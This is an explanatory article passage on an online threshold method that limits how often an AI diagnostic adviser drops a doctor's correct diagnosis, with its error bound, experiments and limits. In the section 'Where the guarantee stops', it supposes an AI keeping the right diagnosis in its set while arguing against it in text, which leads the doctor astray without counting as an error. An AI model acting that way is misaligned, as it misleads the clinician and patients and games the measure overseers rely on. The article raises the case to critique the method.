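The lower threshold keeps the blood clot in the set even if the doctor never explains why she proposed it and even though the AI considers asthma more likely. She may have noticed a swollen leg that the record doesn't mention.

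#### Adjusting the thresholds after each case

In a conversation, the AI's first set influences what the doctor proposes next, so thresholds based on past cases may no longer fit. Noorani and colleagues instead adjust the thresholds after each case, once the right answer is known. Within a case, the doctor and the AI exchange sets and free text for as many rounds as the doctor wants.

The user first chooses what counts as harm. The AI might have to keep the right answer whenever it is in the doctor's latest set, only if she has named it twice in a row, or if she has named it at any point. For each case, E is 1 if the AI broke the chosen rule in any round and 0 if it did not. The method gives every answer a score of 1 minus the AI's probability, and the AI keeps a protected answer if its score is at most τ. After the case,

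new τ = τ + η × (E − ε)

where η is the step size, and τ never goes below zero. A second threshold, λ, works in the same way for recovery, with δ as the target.

For example, let ε be 5%, η be 0.1 and τ be 0.90, so that the AI keeps any diagnosis from the doctor that it considers at least 10% likely. If it wrongly drops one, τ rises by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, to 0.995, and the AI will then keep any diagnosis from her that it considers at least 0.5% likely. After each case without an error, τ falls by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. It takes 19 such cases to undo the effect of one error, so the error rate tends to settle at 1 in 20.

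If τ starts at zero, the method guarantees that after T cases

average of E ≤ ε + (1 + η) / (η × T)

The bound holds because once τ reaches 1, the AI keeps every protected answer, so it can't make another such error and τ can't rise further. Each step raises τ by at most η, so τ never exceeds 1 + η. Since errors raise τ and all other cases lower it, the number of errors can't exceed the target by much. With the numbers above, the excess is at most 1.1 / 0.1 = 11 errors, however many cases there are. The error rate is therefore at most 16% after 100 cases and 6.1% after 1,000.

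The guarantee holds for any doctor and any sequence of patients, even after circumstances change. But it limits the average error rate over all cases, whereas the single-exchange version limits conditional rates. If the doctor names the right diagnosis in only half of the cases, harm in 5% of all cases means harm in 10% of those where it was possible. A loose recovery target may also require nothing of the AI. If the doctor misses the right diagnosis in 30% of cases, an AI that never adds an answer already meets a target of 50%. A hospital that wants conditional rates could adjust each threshold only after cases where its rule applied. The same proof would then limit the error rate among those cases.

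#### Two experiments

Noorani and colleagues first tried the method on synthetic patient records with two language models. GPT-4o-mini played the doctor and saw the patient's age, sex and first symptoms. DeepSeek-Chat played the AI adviser and saw other symptoms and findings. The simulated doctor named two diagnoses in each round, for up to six rounds. Error rates settled near their targets. The simulated doctor abandoned correct first diagnoses more often when the researchers allowed more harm, and corrected more of its mistakes when they set a stricter recovery target.

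This response came partly from the instructions, which told the simulated doctor not to "stubbornly repeat" its answer and said that the AI had clinical evidence for its suggestions. A real doctor might keep her diagnosis longer or give it up sooner.

In the second experiment, 50 human participants each did 20 rounds of a counting task, which gave 1,000 interactions. In each round, they saw an image full of shapes for one second and guessed how many there were of one kind, giving a range of three consecutive numbers. The AI had a version of the image obscured by visual noise and replied with its own set of numbers. Participants then saw the image for another half second and revised their range. The AI updated its set, and the participants gave a final answer.

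The researchers assigned participants to three versions of the method. Versions A and B had harm targets of 5% and 30%, respectively, and both had a recovery target of 50%. Version C had the same harm target as A but allowed the AI to fail at recovery in 70% of cases. Participants took part one at a time so that each version could adjust its thresholds after every case and carry them over to the next participant.

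| What happened | When the AI's set omitted the right number | When the AI's set included it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants abandoned a correct first answer (version A) | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Participants corrected a wrong first answer (version B) | 6.4% | 35.8% |

The first row suggests that an AI that drops a correct answer often leads the person to drop it too. However, the comparison is conditional on the AI's errors, which did not occur at random. The AI probably made more errors on crowded images, where participants were also less sure and more likely to change their answers anyway. The 35.3% also rests on few cases. An error rate of 5% in a third of 1,000 interactions gives about 17 errors, so the figure may represent only six abandoned answers.

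Comparing whole versions avoids the problem of difficult images, because participants did not choose their version. People abandoned correct answers more often with B than with A, and corrected mistakes more often with A than with C, as expected from the targets. With about 17 people per version, differences between the participants could still have contributed to these results. Everyone used some version of the method, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done better without the AI or with ordinary one-way advice.

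#### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers only the AI's set, not the accompanying text or the doctor's decision. An AI could keep the blood clot in its set but argue in its message that asthma is far more likely. The doctor might then drop her correct diagnosis of a clot, and the method would record no error. So the hospital should also count how often doctors abandon correct answers.

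The average error rate can also be low while one group of patients suffers most of the harm. After 1,000 cases, the bound of 6.1% allows 61 errors. If all of them fell on 160 patients who had recently started a drug, the AI would have dropped the right answer for 38% of that group. Separate thresholds for different groups would help only if the hospital can identify the groups, and the AI often doesn't know who has started the drug. The bound also doesn't limit the size of the sets. An AI with poor information may need large sets to avoid errors, so reports should include the average number of answers per set.

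The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it suits diagnoses better than treatment plans written in free text. With only two treatments, it becomes a rule for when the AI should contradict the doctor. Suppose she proposes B and the model gives B a 20% chance, which is a score of 0.80. If τ is 0.90, the AI keeps B and can list A beside it, which leaves the choice to her. If τ is 0.70, the AI drops B and recommends only A.

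However, the hospital can adjust τ only if it later learns the right answer. As with the agreement protocol, it can learn this for many diagnoses but not for the choice between A and B. For such choices, the hospital can still measure harm with written cases, but it can't control harm among its own patients by adjusting τ.
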